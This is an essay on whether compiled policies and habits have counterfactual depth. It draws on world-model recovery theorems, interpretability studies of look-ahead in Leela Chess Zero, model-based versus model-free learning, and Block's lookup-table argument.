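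When k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a perfect agent goes right. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it goes left. The outsider raises k from 0 and sees the agent switch at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10, or 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 40% could switch at either 7 or 8, because at 7 the two chances are close enough that it might choose the worse option. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

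The error in each estimate P̂ is at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts need a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the first move takes one. For a perfect agent and P = 0.7, the limit on the error is then about 0.145. With a thousand attempts it falls to about 0.0145. The outsider can recover an accurate model even from a poor agent if the agent can pursue long enough goals, because a larger n can offset any failure rate below 1. For outcomes that are certain, like those in the original example, the right-hand side is zero, so the outsider recovers their probabilities exactly. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the limit with ten attempts is about 3 percentage points, more than the chance itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

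The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach with its next move and has no competence beyond that. Its policy can't be used to put limits on the probability of any outcome. To choose well, the agent needs to know only which action has the best chance of success, not whether that chance is 90% or 9%. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect and would reveal nothing about those effects. A short-sighted agent may still respond correctly to many different goals, so its behaviour can depend on what each move would bring about even though nobody could extract a model from it.

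### How much the theorem shows

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then queried each one with a simpler version of the procedure. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But every agent in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the result shows only that querying an agent can recover a model it already has. The experiment doesn't test a compiled policy with no explicit model inside it, which is the case that matters for habits. The only evidence for that case is the proof.

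Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the original proof's assumptions, including that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A model of the environment can also be recovered from an agent that chooses partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent could toss a fair coin between the two halves of every goal and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing about the environment could be learned from its choices. The estimates are also less precise when the agent randomises. With ten attempts, P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 20%, the limit on the error is about 0.37, compared with 0.16 for an agent that does not randomise.

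Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Each question in the wind example covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, and an agent needs considerable competence to handle such goals. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes's version offers only two sequences at a time, such as several successes in a row or a single failure. A perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (a 34% chance) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (24%). We can infer from these two choices that the true probability of success is between 68% and 72%.

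The other extension, to agents that cannot see which state they are in, reveals more about the theorem than about agents. It holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, and explains that because there is no deadline, the agent can wander at random after its first move and still meet the goal eventually. It only needs to calculate, at the first move, which half of the goal is more likely. It may even reach the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes expects that a penalty for taking too long might make this result false. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world.

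This limits what the theorem can contribute to a theory of consciousness. Richens and colleagues mention active inference and theories of consciousness among the accounts that assume agents have world models, and they suggest that their proof justifies the assumption. It does so for agents that are competent at many long goals. The recovered probabilities are also of the right kind, because they specify what would follow from each action the agent could take. But the theorem establishes nothing about agents that are competent at a narrower range of goals.

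### What an outsider can recover from each agent

The habit agent has no input for a goal, so it goes left and then right whatever goal an outsider sets. If the goal is to reach C, the best possible chance of success is 100% and the habit agent's is 0, so its failure rate is 1 and the limit on the error becomes infinite. Its policy yields no model of the four paths. This answers the triviality problem for the habit agent, because an observer can attribute four futures to it but cannot recover them from its policy.

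A network trained to win at chess is in a similar position under the theorem, however well it plays, because it pursues only one goal. The value-reading agent's inputs, by contrast, include what A, B, C and D are worth, so an outsider can set one outcome's worth to 1 and the others to 0, and see which way the agent goes from the start. Four such trials are enough in the original example, where the result of every move is certain. The test gives the following results for the agents introduced so far, including the active inference agent with a strong habit prior.

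| Agent | Futures it scores as it makes its first choice | Outcomes an outsider can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4 | A, B, C and D |
| Habit agent | None | None |
| Successor agent | 2 | B and C |
| Value-reading agent | None by any explicit procedure | A, B, C and D, if its training covered such values |
| Planner with a strong habit prior | 4 | None |

The successor agent has stored nothing about A or D for its first move, so it has no preference when one of them is the only outcome worth having. The last two rows are a bigger problem for the idea that recoverability measures depth. An outsider can recover a complete map from the value-reading agent, although it runs no rollouts. The outsider recovers nothing from the planner with the habit prior, although it scores all four futures, because a difference of 1 in worth is too small to overcome the prior. If the outsider raised the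 differences above about 4.6, the planner would change course. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

### Whether the agent uses the model

A motoring guide might list the quickest route between every pair of towns, and someone who studied the whole guide could work out most of the road network. But a driver who looks up one route doesn't reconstruct the network or use a map. The value-reading agent could be like the driver. Its answers to all possible questions together determine a model of the four paths, but it answers only one question on any trip.

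Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. If two agents have the same policy, the procedure recovers the same model from both, even if one plans and the other consults a lookup table. The conference version was titled *General agents need world models* (2025). The word "contain" in the current title is closer to what the theorem establishes, because an agent can contain information that plays no separate part in its choices.

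One could try to recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, instead of a true one. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure does this if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what is in dispute for a compiled policy.

Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from inside the agent. Researchers who study neural networks look for internal states that represent, say, the position of a piece on a board, change them, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. For the value-reading agent, one would look for a state that encodes "right, then left leads to C", change it to "leads to D", and see whether the agent stopped going that way when C became valuable. If no such state exists, and the four paths are spread through the parameters so that they can be recovered only from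 the full set of answers, the agent has the information a model contains but no part that works as a model.

Looking at internal states also matters because there may be no behaviour to observe. Wiese and Friston discuss "islands of awareness", a term that Tim Bayne and colleagues introduced for possible streams of consciousness cut off from both the senses and the muscles, for instance in a brain kept alive outside the body. If there are such cases, nobody could question them about goals, and any model they have must be in their internal states. Behaviour also can't distinguish two habit agents when one has kept the planner's tables and the other has erased them. They make the same moves for the same reason and give the same useless answers to every question about goals. If depth belongs to the stored model, the first has a counterfactual depth of four and the second has none, although the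 tables don't affect what either agent does.

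## Depth as simulation at the moment of choice

If depth instead consists in evaluating alternative futures, the stored tables make no difference. Both habit agents go left and then right without working out where any path leads, so neither has any depth while it acts. The planner evaluates four futures as it sets off, but only A and B are still possible at the left-hand junction, so its depth falls to two. When it reaches B, it has nothing left to choose. On this reading, an agent can gain and lose depth within seconds, and even one that knows how to plan has no depth while it isn't planning.

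### Inference as something that happens

Friston describes consciousness as a process, like the weather or evolution, and not as a state. He also connects the level of consciousness with the thickness of a system's inference about the near future and past, and inference is something a system does. His phrase "can simulate multiple futures" could refer to an ability that the system isn't using. But he also says that a conscious system selects the action with the least surprising outcome, which fits better with depth as simulation during a choice than with depth as an ability. This reading also accounts for dreamless sleep, because a sleeper may still know the roads but isn't evaluating any route.

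Limanowski and Friston distinguish unconscious processes, which are confined to the here and now, from conscious ones, which work with a model that reaches far into the future. Because these are kinds of process, a single person can run both at once. Limanowski and Friston link the degree of consciousness to how far active planning extends, not to how many levels perception has, so a skilled movement could involve an elaborate perceptual hierarchy and still rank low in consciousness. They add that if complex actions require deep searches through possible plans, those searches should be available to consciousness. If an action no longer needs a search, there would be no search to be available.

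*Conscious active inference I* adds a time limit of a few hundred milliseconds and argues that ordinary neurons may be too slow to simulate possible futures and select a plan within it. In one model it cites, 1,260 simulated neurons added their inputs accurately only when the modellers averaged over 1,008 trials. To add them accurately in a single trial, a brain might therefore need more than a million neurons. The paper proposes a quantum mechanism instead, but concedes that its estimates rest on two modelling studies and are not conclusive.

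The paper also understates the number of plans, because it multiplies the number of time steps by the number of actions available at each. For two options over ten steps, that gives 20 instead of 1,024. If scoring each path took a millisecond, an agent that scored them one at a time could cover seven successive two-way choices in the 200 milliseconds the paper allows, but not eight. Compiling its plans would save time, but by the paper's criterion the agent might then stop being conscious of the choice.

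Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use counterfactual depth as a criterion for cognition, not consciousness. They compare three imaginary creatures. The simplest resembles a bacterium that keeps swimming while food is getting more plentiful and otherwise turns at random. The second has an internal clock, so it can slow its metabolism in the evening before the water cools. It acts on a prediction, but it doesn't compare courses of action. Only the most complex creature evaluates what would follow from different actions, and Corcoran and colleagues argue that it needs a model with counterfactual depth to do so.

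A well-practised habit resembles the behaviour of the creature with the clock. It suits the future that has usually come about, and the agent considers no others. Corcoran and colleagues describe cognition as a capacity to detach from the present, so they do not claim that cognition lapses whenever that capacity is idle. But they require depth because comparing plans requires it, and this reason does not apply to an agent that has stopped comparing plans.

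### Why a habit would have no depth

The case against the habit agent starts from a definition of counterfactual depth as the number of alternative futures an agent is evaluating at a given moment. One objection is that people are conscious when they have nothing to decide, for instance while watching a sunset. Active inference treats looking and attending as actions, so one reply is that someone watching a sunset is constantly selecting where to look next. But the same reply gives depth to a driver on a familiar road, who also selects where to look. The case against the habit agent would then show only that the steering lacks depth, leaving open whether the driver does.

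The next premise is that evaluating a future means simulating it, or computing something that represents the situation an action would lead to. Looking up an earlier evaluation, such as the stored probabilities that Maisto and colleagues' simulated rat retrieves, does not count. The successor agent is a harder case, because it compares two predicted outcomes, B and C, without working through the steps that lead to either.

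The argument then needs the premise that an agent following a compiled policy simulates nothing. If all three claims are true, the agent has no counterfactual depth while it follows the policy. If depth is also necessary for consciousness, then selecting the action is not a conscious process.

The premise about compiled policies is true of the habit agent, which only looks up two entries. But it does not follow from the definition of a compiled policy, which leaves open how the policy computes its choices. A large network might learn to look ahead internally because this helps it match the planner, and researchers can test for this by examining its internal states.

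### Finding a future move inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with search switched off. Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of searches by an earlier version, so it is a compiled policy. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer updates a set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

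The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that Leela itself failed to solve. This left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network receives only the starting position and has to output only the knight move.

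To see whether the network also contained information about the rook move, Jenner and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from another network's activations. Their probe had to predict the square where White's second move would land. Using activations after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters. A powerful enough probe might learn to solve the puzzles by itself from whatever information about the board the activations contain, but the low score for the random copy shows that the trained network did most of the computation.

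Successful decoding does not show that the network uses the information. A classifier trained on the habit agent's behaviour could predict with complete accuracy, as the agent set off, that it would turn right at the next junction, because it always does. The agent itself need not represent that junction when it sets off. A network can also contain information that does not affect its choice. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that probes could recover information about the opponent's replies from Leela, but direct interventions gave no conclusive evidence that those replies influenced its move.

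### Intervening on the look-ahead

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on its internal states. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another. A small value-reading agent can illustrate the method by comparing the four values in two layers, first finding the better one on each side.

With the original worths of 2, 5, 4 and 1, the first layer produces 5 and 4, so the agent goes left. With B reduced to 0, it produces 2 and 4, so the agent goes right. If we run the agent on the original worths again but replace the 5 with the 2 from the other run, the agent goes right, which shows that its choice depends on this number. Replacing the other number has no effect, because it is 4 in both runs.

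Jenner and colleagues did the same with pairs of chess positions that differed in one small detail, such as an added or missing piece. They chose details that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that they could test for more than simple rules of thumb. They copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, doing this for the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average.

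They also traced how information about the second move reached the first. Leela passes information between squares through attention heads, and each head has 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every other. In one head in layer 12, a single weight controls the flow from the square of White's second move to the square of its first. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so this route cannot account for all of Leela's play.

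Another experiment gives better evidence that the network represents a future position. Some of Leela's heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as a rook or a knight. Jenner and colleagues used these heads to block information about what a piece would do from the square it was going to reach, while leaving the move to that square intact. In the example, they blocked information about what a rook would attack from h4, although no rook was there yet. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece, or information from a random square, had little effect.

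These results come mainly from one kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replied on the square where White had just moved, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker when the opponent replied on a different square. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, but they suggest that the chess transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar design and strength, may also look ahead internally.

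### One line of play or several

Jenner and colleagues looked only for moves along the best line of play, and they note that they did not test whether Leela compares that line with others. Their results therefore support temporal depth, because the network represents what it will do after the opponent replies, but they do not show counterfactual depth greater than one.

Cruz looked for such comparisons. In 609 puzzles suited to studying alternative moves, he altered the squares involved in one sequence of moves and found that the network often switched to the other sequence. He concludes that Leela considers several sequences. In separate tests on longer puzzles, he used probes to find information about moves as far as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The probes became less accurate with distance, and the seventh move appeared to be near the limit.

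A network that evaluates two futures and picks the better one would switch in this way, but so would a network in which two pattern detectors each recommend a move and the stronger recommendation wins. Removing the first pattern would then let the second detector's recommendation win, even if neither detector represented where its move led. The experiment would be more conclusive if it also showed that the network computed the consequences of the sequence it rejected, as Jenner and colleagues showed for the one it chose.

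Researchers have also studied agents that learned without any planner to copy. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a type of recurrent network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues had studied in 2019. The network has no explicit model of the game, yet it behaves as if it planned. The researchers found concepts useful for planning inside the network, along with plans for pushing boxes to targets, and they could steer the agent by altering a plan.

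The steering shows that the plans affect what the agent does. It does not by itself show that the agent weighed those plans against others, since changing an agent's only plan would also change its route. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) have since also reported planning in Sokoban agents. A policy can therefore come to contain look-ahead through learning from reward as well as through compilation.

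Some other networks solve problems that appear to need a step-by-step procedure without using one. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that language models can do arithmetic with collections of rules of thumb. Skilled behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a policy simulates anything, and the result for Leela may not hold for other networks.

### When the look-ahead loses

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output stage to the activations after each layer, which shows what move the network would play if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer selected the winning move but the full network did not, and 23,601 solved ones using otherwise the same criteria. They also required the network to find the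 rest of the winning line once it was shown the first move.

The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Probes recovered White's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same single attention weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer, Sandmann and colleagues found that removing this weight took the move out of first place in 29.9%.

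The later layers appear to favor safe moves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network most often played a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to threats from the opponent. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, and adjustments in random directions had much less effect. The intervention also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

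Leela in these positions is like the active inference agent with a strong habit prior, which scored all four outcomes correctly and still went to the worthless one. In both, a learned preference overrules a correct calculation. The causal experiments cover one network, and the adjustment doesn't show exactly how the preference works. But the experiments do show that a simulation can influence the probability of an action without determining which action is chosen.

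### What makes a computation a simulation

Look-ahead in a network counts as simulation of alternatives only if some of its intermediate states represent future situations. Action values are not enough. In the running example, a model-free learner at the start also has a value of 5 for going left and 4 for going right, and it picks the larger. If comparing values were sufficient, this learner would have a counterfactual depth of two despite having no information about where either move leads. By contrast, the planner's choice depends on its predictions. If we change its prediction so that "left, right" leads to D, the value of that plan falls from 5 to 1, and the planner goes to C instead. The model-free learner has no such prediction to change.

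A simulation of alternatives must also include at least two futures that differ in what the agent does. A chess network that represented three possible replies to a single move would still have a counterfactual depth of one, because those branches depend on the opponent, as the tide forecaster's depend on the weather. The robot that imagines a route and adjusts it until the route reaches a goal is a borderline case, because it represents future situations but only to improve a single plan.

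Finally, the choice has to depend on the comparison. Someone on their way to the restaurant where they always eat can picture three others. If nothing they picture could change where they go, they are imagining alternatives without choosing between them. A strict version of this condition, requiring the comparison to settle each choice, would exclude the agent with the strong habit prior and Leela in the forgotten puzzles.

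A looser version is more plausible: the comparison must be able to change the choice for some values of the outcomes. The agent with the habit prior would then qualify, because it changes course when the difference in value is large enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants depth to consist only in what happens at the moment of choice. Whether the agent would have chosen differently under other values depends on how it is disposed to behave, so a list of the computations it actually ran would not settle the matter.

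### Whether a single pass counts

A defender of the decision-time reading could require rollouts to proceed one step at a time, which would exclude Leela's policy network whatever its activations represented. One reason for this requirement is that such a rollout applies the same knowledge of what actions do at every step, for as many steps as a problem requires. Leela's apparent limit at the seventh move is the kind one would expect of a network with a fixed number of layers, and Cruz also found that Leela relied on different attention heads for different patterns of capture. But he found signs that it handled the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, which suggests some reuse.

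These differences affect how far a system can simulate, but they do not rule out simulation in a single pass. The planner could score its four plans in parallel on four processors and would still be evaluating four futures. A single pass also computes in stages. In the puzzles, the square of White's second move matters most around layers 10 and 11, after which its influence moves to the square of the first move. Information about the second move is therefore available before the network settles on the first, which is the order planning requires.

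Any rollout of fixed length can also be rewritten as a network without loops by giving each step its own layers. The two versions compute the same intermediate states in the same order. If the version with a loop has a counterfactual depth of four, it is hard to see why writing out the steps would reduce it to zero. Some theories of consciousness require loops in the processing, but that requirement doesn't change how many futures a system evaluates.

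Speed also supports this conclusion. Evaluating alternatives in parallel makes it easier to meet the time limit in *Conscious active inference I*, and a single pass of Leela's policy network falls well within it. The limit can only sensibly apply to each cycle of simulation within a decision, because a person who thinks about a chess move for ten minutes would far exceed it if it applied to the whole decision.

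If parallel evaluation counts, then depth is lost when the intermediate states are lost. A table with the planner's answer to every possible question would produce the same choices, but no step in it would represent C while the agent considered going right. A network can fall between the table and the planner by keeping some intermediate states and skipping others, and training might move it gradually from one towards the other.

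### The planner, the habit agent and the value-reading agent

These conditions give the following results at the first choice. The value-reading agent is the small version with two layers.

| Agent | Do its states stand for future situations? | Alternatives it compares | Depth at the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes, along all four paths | Four plans | 4 |
| Planner with a strong habit prior | Yes, along all four paths | Four plans, with a bias towards one | 4 on the looser condition |
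| Habit agent | No | None | 0 |
| Value-reading agent | No, they give only amounts of worth | Four numbers | 0 |
| Leela's policy network | Yes, in some tactical positions | Probably more than one line in some positions | Above 1 in some positions, if it evaluates the rival line |

The argument succeeds against the habit agent, because that agent has no depth. It does not extend to all compiled policies, because Leela's network is one and represents at least one future that affects its choice. Whether the network has full counterfactual depth depends on whether it also represents rival lines, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence about the best line.

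The value-reading agent's zero is more open to dispute. Its first layer computes the highest value available on each side. The 5 could be read as "what I would get by going left", a future that depends on the agent's action. But the model-free learner's 5 has the same meaning, and it doesn't stand for reaching B in particular. The layout is built into the first layer's connections, which pair A with B because both lie behind the left-hand door. Nothing the agent computes on a given trial stands for being at the junction, turning right or arriving at B.

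This result applies to the small network, not to every system with the same inputs and outputs. A larger network trained on the same examples might work out the result of each path internally before choosing, which would give it a depth of four. Both networks would go to the same place for any set of values. If depth is simulation, the small value-reading network has the same depth as the habit agent, even though only the network takes account of what its actions are now worth.

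## Depth as sensitivity to changed consequences

When B loses its value, the planner and the value-reading agent go to C, while the habit agent still goes to B and gets nothing. On the sensitivity reading, an agent has counterfactual depth if its choices would change correctly whenever the consequences of its actions changed, however it produces those choices. Its depth at the start of the example is then the number of outcomes whose value can affect its first move, which is four for the planner and the value-reading agent, two for the successor agent and zero for the habit agent.

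On this reading, an agent should count as sensitive only if it changes course once it has information about the changed consequences, without first repeating the old action and learning from the result. The devaluation test imposes this condition by withholding the outcome. Without this condition, even a model-free learner would qualify.

### Seth's counterfactual richness

Anil Seth's account of perception raises a similar question about how an agent has to hold its counterfactuals. On his account, as summarised in *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models* (Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2014), the brain predicts both the sensory input it is receiving and the input it would receive if it acted in other ways. Someone looking at a tomato sees only the front, but their model also covers how the view would change if they leaned to one side or picked the tomato up,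 even if they do neither.

Seth calls a model that covers many such possibilities counterfactually rich. He uses richness to explain perceptual presence, the sense that what one sees is really there. A person with synaesthesia may see red whenever they read a certain letter, without taking the red to be a property of the page. Seth's explanation is that the model behind this red is counterfactually poor, because moving their head would not change the red in the many ways it changes the look of a tomato.

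Madary (2014), in *Perceptual presence without counterfactual richness*, objects that senses other than vision provide counterexamples, and suggests modifying the view. The smell of burning might be a counterexample, since it can seem to come from something real even though few movements would change it in an orderly way. Otworowska and colleagues point out that Seth deliberately left out the detailed mathematics, so his proposal gives no way to calculate how rich a model is.

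It is also unclear whether the brain has to represent these predictions explicitly. Seth built on the work of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who hold that perceiving depends on mastering the regular ways in which sensory input changes with movement. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, says this mastery could consist of states inside the agent or could also depend on the agent's surroundings. He recommends that Seth shift the emphasis from the brain to the world. Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar question whether an account of presence needs representations at all.

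A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed. If the wind moves the ball, the fielder runs differently, but never needs to predict where it will land. The fielder is sensitive to many possible flights without representing any of them. If this kind of skill is enough for counterfactual richness, a compiled policy can have it. If richness requires explicit predictions, the fielder's behaviour cannot establish it, and we have to look in the agent's model or simulations.

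### Imitating a planner in the two-step task

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they use behaviour to detect planning. Gillan and colleagues sorted people into model-based and model-free learners using a version of the two-step task, in which a first choice leads with some uncertainty to one of two places that give rewards at changing rates. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that agents that cannot look ahead can perform this task much as a planner would.

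They worked mainly with a simplified version, in which an agent chooses between two options, say a circle and a square. The circle leads to a red room on 80% of trials and to a blue room on the other 20%, and the square does the reverse. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the rooms swap these rates every 50 trials. A planner estimates how often each room gives a reward and combines this with the chance of reaching it. After a reward in the room its choice was less likely to reach, the planner tends to switch options, whereas a simple model-free learner tends to repeat its choice.

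The original task has the less reliable routes and drifting rewards of Gillan and colleagues' game, plus a second choice in each room. With so much randomness, planning gains almost nothing. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials, the model-free learner on 55.8% and an agent choosing at random on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning did not improve performance on the original task. In the simplified version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

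Akam and colleagues then gave two agents a richer description of their situation. One of them, the "reward-as-cue" agent, treats the result of the last trial as a signal and learns a response to each of the four possible results.

| Result of the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in the red room | Circle |
| Reward in the blue room | Square |
| No reward in the red room | Square |
| No reward in the blue room | Circle |

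The result of a single trial indicates the better room 80% of the time. Choosing the option that usually leads to that room earns a reward on 68% of trials if the room really is better and on 32% if it isn't, so the agent should succeed on about 60% of trials. In the simulations it did better than the model-free learners. When the rooms swap reward rates, the agent needs no new entries, because the results change which entry it uses. Its weakness is that only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials.

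The "latent-state" agent doesn't have this weakness. It estimates the probability that the red room is the better one, and updates the estimate after every trial. If the estimate starts at 50%, one reward in the red room raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94% if the rooms have not changed over in between. The agent then follows a fixed rule, usually choosing the circle if red is probably better and the square if blue is. It earned rewards at a rate that was not significantly different from the planner's, and its pattern of choices looked very similar. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by comparing how well different models fitted the simulated choices, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, while human participants typically complete about 200 trials.

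Neither agent has a record of where the circle leads. The circle's destination affects only which option the rule recommends, since the agents would have learned the opposite rule if the circle had usually led to the blue room.

Akam and colleagues doubt that strategies like these explain most of the human results, because participants had little practice and the experimenters had told them how the task worked. In one study they cite, however, model-based play became resistant to interference from a demanding second task only after substantial extra training. They suggest that people might have replaced looking ahead with an estimate of the hidden state and a fixed response to it. An experienced commuter could similarly check only whether it is rush hour and then take the route that usually works best.

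To block such strategies, an experimenter can sometimes reverse which option leads to which room. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task with these reversals. If the circle starts leading mostly to the blue room, the reward-as-cue agent's four entries send it to the wrong room. Until it relearned them, it would get a reward on only about 40% of trials, which is worse than choosing at random. A planner that keeps track of where the options lead can adjust. But Akam and colleagues note that a fixed rule could in principle solve even this version, if the hidden state it estimated included both which room is better and which option leads there.

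### When the paths change places

The same kind of reversal distinguishes the planner from the value-reading agent. Suppose that going left twice now leads to B, and going left then right leads to A, while the outcomes keep their original values of 2, 5, 4 and 1. Once told of the swap, the planner scores its plans again, goes left twice and gets 5. The value-reading agent receives the same four values as before, so it goes left, then right, and gets 2. Telling it about the swap would make no difference, because it has no input for where the paths lead.

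| Agent | Worth obtained when B falls to 0 | Worth obtained when the two left-hand paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4 | 5 |
| Planner with a strong habit prior | 0 | 2 |
| Successor agent | 4 | 2 |
| Value-reading agent | 4 | 2 |
| Habit agent | 0 | 2 |

The successor agent fails because its record of where each move leads is out of date. The planner with the habit prior takes the swap into account, but the gain of 3 from switching plans is too small to outweigh its 99 repetitions of the old plan.

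Sensitivity is therefore always relative to a set of changes. The value-reading agent matches the planner if the set includes only changes in worth, but falls short once it includes the swap. A new policy trained with the layout of the paths as an extra input would handle the swap, but might fail if a door were locked or a third door appeared. The planner has limits too, since it can respond only to changes that its model can represent. If its model allowed only two doors, it could not respond to a third.

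On this reading, a claim that an agent has a counterfactual depth of four is incomplete unless we specify which changes count. We could count every change the planner could handle, but then the planner would score perfectly by definition. We could instead count the changes an agent is likely to meet, but in a world where nothing changed, the habit agent would then be as deep as the planner.

### A table for every case

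Someone who knows the set of changes in advance can also write down the right answer to each one. If each of the four outcomes can be worth any whole number from 0 to 5, a table with 6⁴ = 1,296 rows covers every change in worth. The four outcomes can also be assigned to the four paths in 24 ways, so a table of 31,104 rows covers every combination of worth and layout. Each row stores only two moves, so the whole table would take less than 8 kilobytes.

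An agent that looks up its moves in this table goes wherever the planner would go after any of the changes in the set. If depth depends only on how an agent would choose under each of these changes, then the table has the same depth as the planner. The argument is valid and the table matches the planner by construction, so the only way to resist the conclusion is to deny that depth depends only on those choices.

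It may seem arbitrary to deny that the table has counterfactual depth just because it reaches the same answers by a different method from ours. The philosopher Michael Dummett held that if a Martian or a robot learned to use a human language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge of meaning as a human speaker, however different its internal mechanisms. Someone who took the same view of counterfactual depth would say that the table has it and simply reaches its answers quickly.

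### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block constructed a case against views like Dummett's. He imagined programmers giving a machine a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence to the machine, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types that conversation's next sentence. It continues this way for an hour and always replies sensibly, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

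Block argues that the machine's replies only repeat its programmers' thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and so appears to play brilliantly while contributing nothing himself. Block infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view allows for intelligent Martians with unfamiliar mechanisms, and excludes only some ways of producing sensible behaviour, including the machine's.

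*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the inference and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. A defender of the sensitivity reading could reply the same way about the table and look for another change that would expose it. But any such change can be added to the table, unless there is no limit to the changes.

Block's argument relies on our agreeing that his machine has no intelligence. We don't need a similar agreement about counterfactual depth, because it is defined by the number of alternative futures that a model or inference covers. Each row of the table describes a present situation and gives two moves, but does not describe what would follow from either move or any other. The table distinguishes 31,104 situations but covers no futures, so its perfect sensitivity does not give it depth.

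### Size and generalisation as replies

Block estimates, with figures he calls arbitrary, that his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe, so it could not exist in any ordinary sense. He replies that a claim about what intelligence is fails if it is even logically possible for an unintelligent system to meet it. The same standard applies to the sensitivity reading if it is meant to define depth, and in the running example the counterexample would fit on any computer.

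The size of the task matters more if we treat sensitivity as evidence about an agent's internal processing. Three two-way choices in a row lead to eight outcomes. If each outcome can have one of six levels of worth, a table covering every combination of worth and layout would need about 68 billion rows. Ten choices lead to 1,024 outcomes, and covering the changes in worth alone would take around 10⁷⁹⁷ rows. An agent that chose correctly in a large random sample of these cases could not be using a complete table, so it would have to be combining the information in some way that needs less storage.

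A table also gives no action for cases outside its rows. If D's worth rose to 6, the table would have no entry for it, whereas the planner would go right twice and collect the 6. The small two-layer value-reading network would also succeed, because it only compares numbers and can compare new ones, but none of its states represents arriving at D. Generalising to new cases is therefore evidence that an agent isn't using a table, but it doesn't show that the agent simulates anything.

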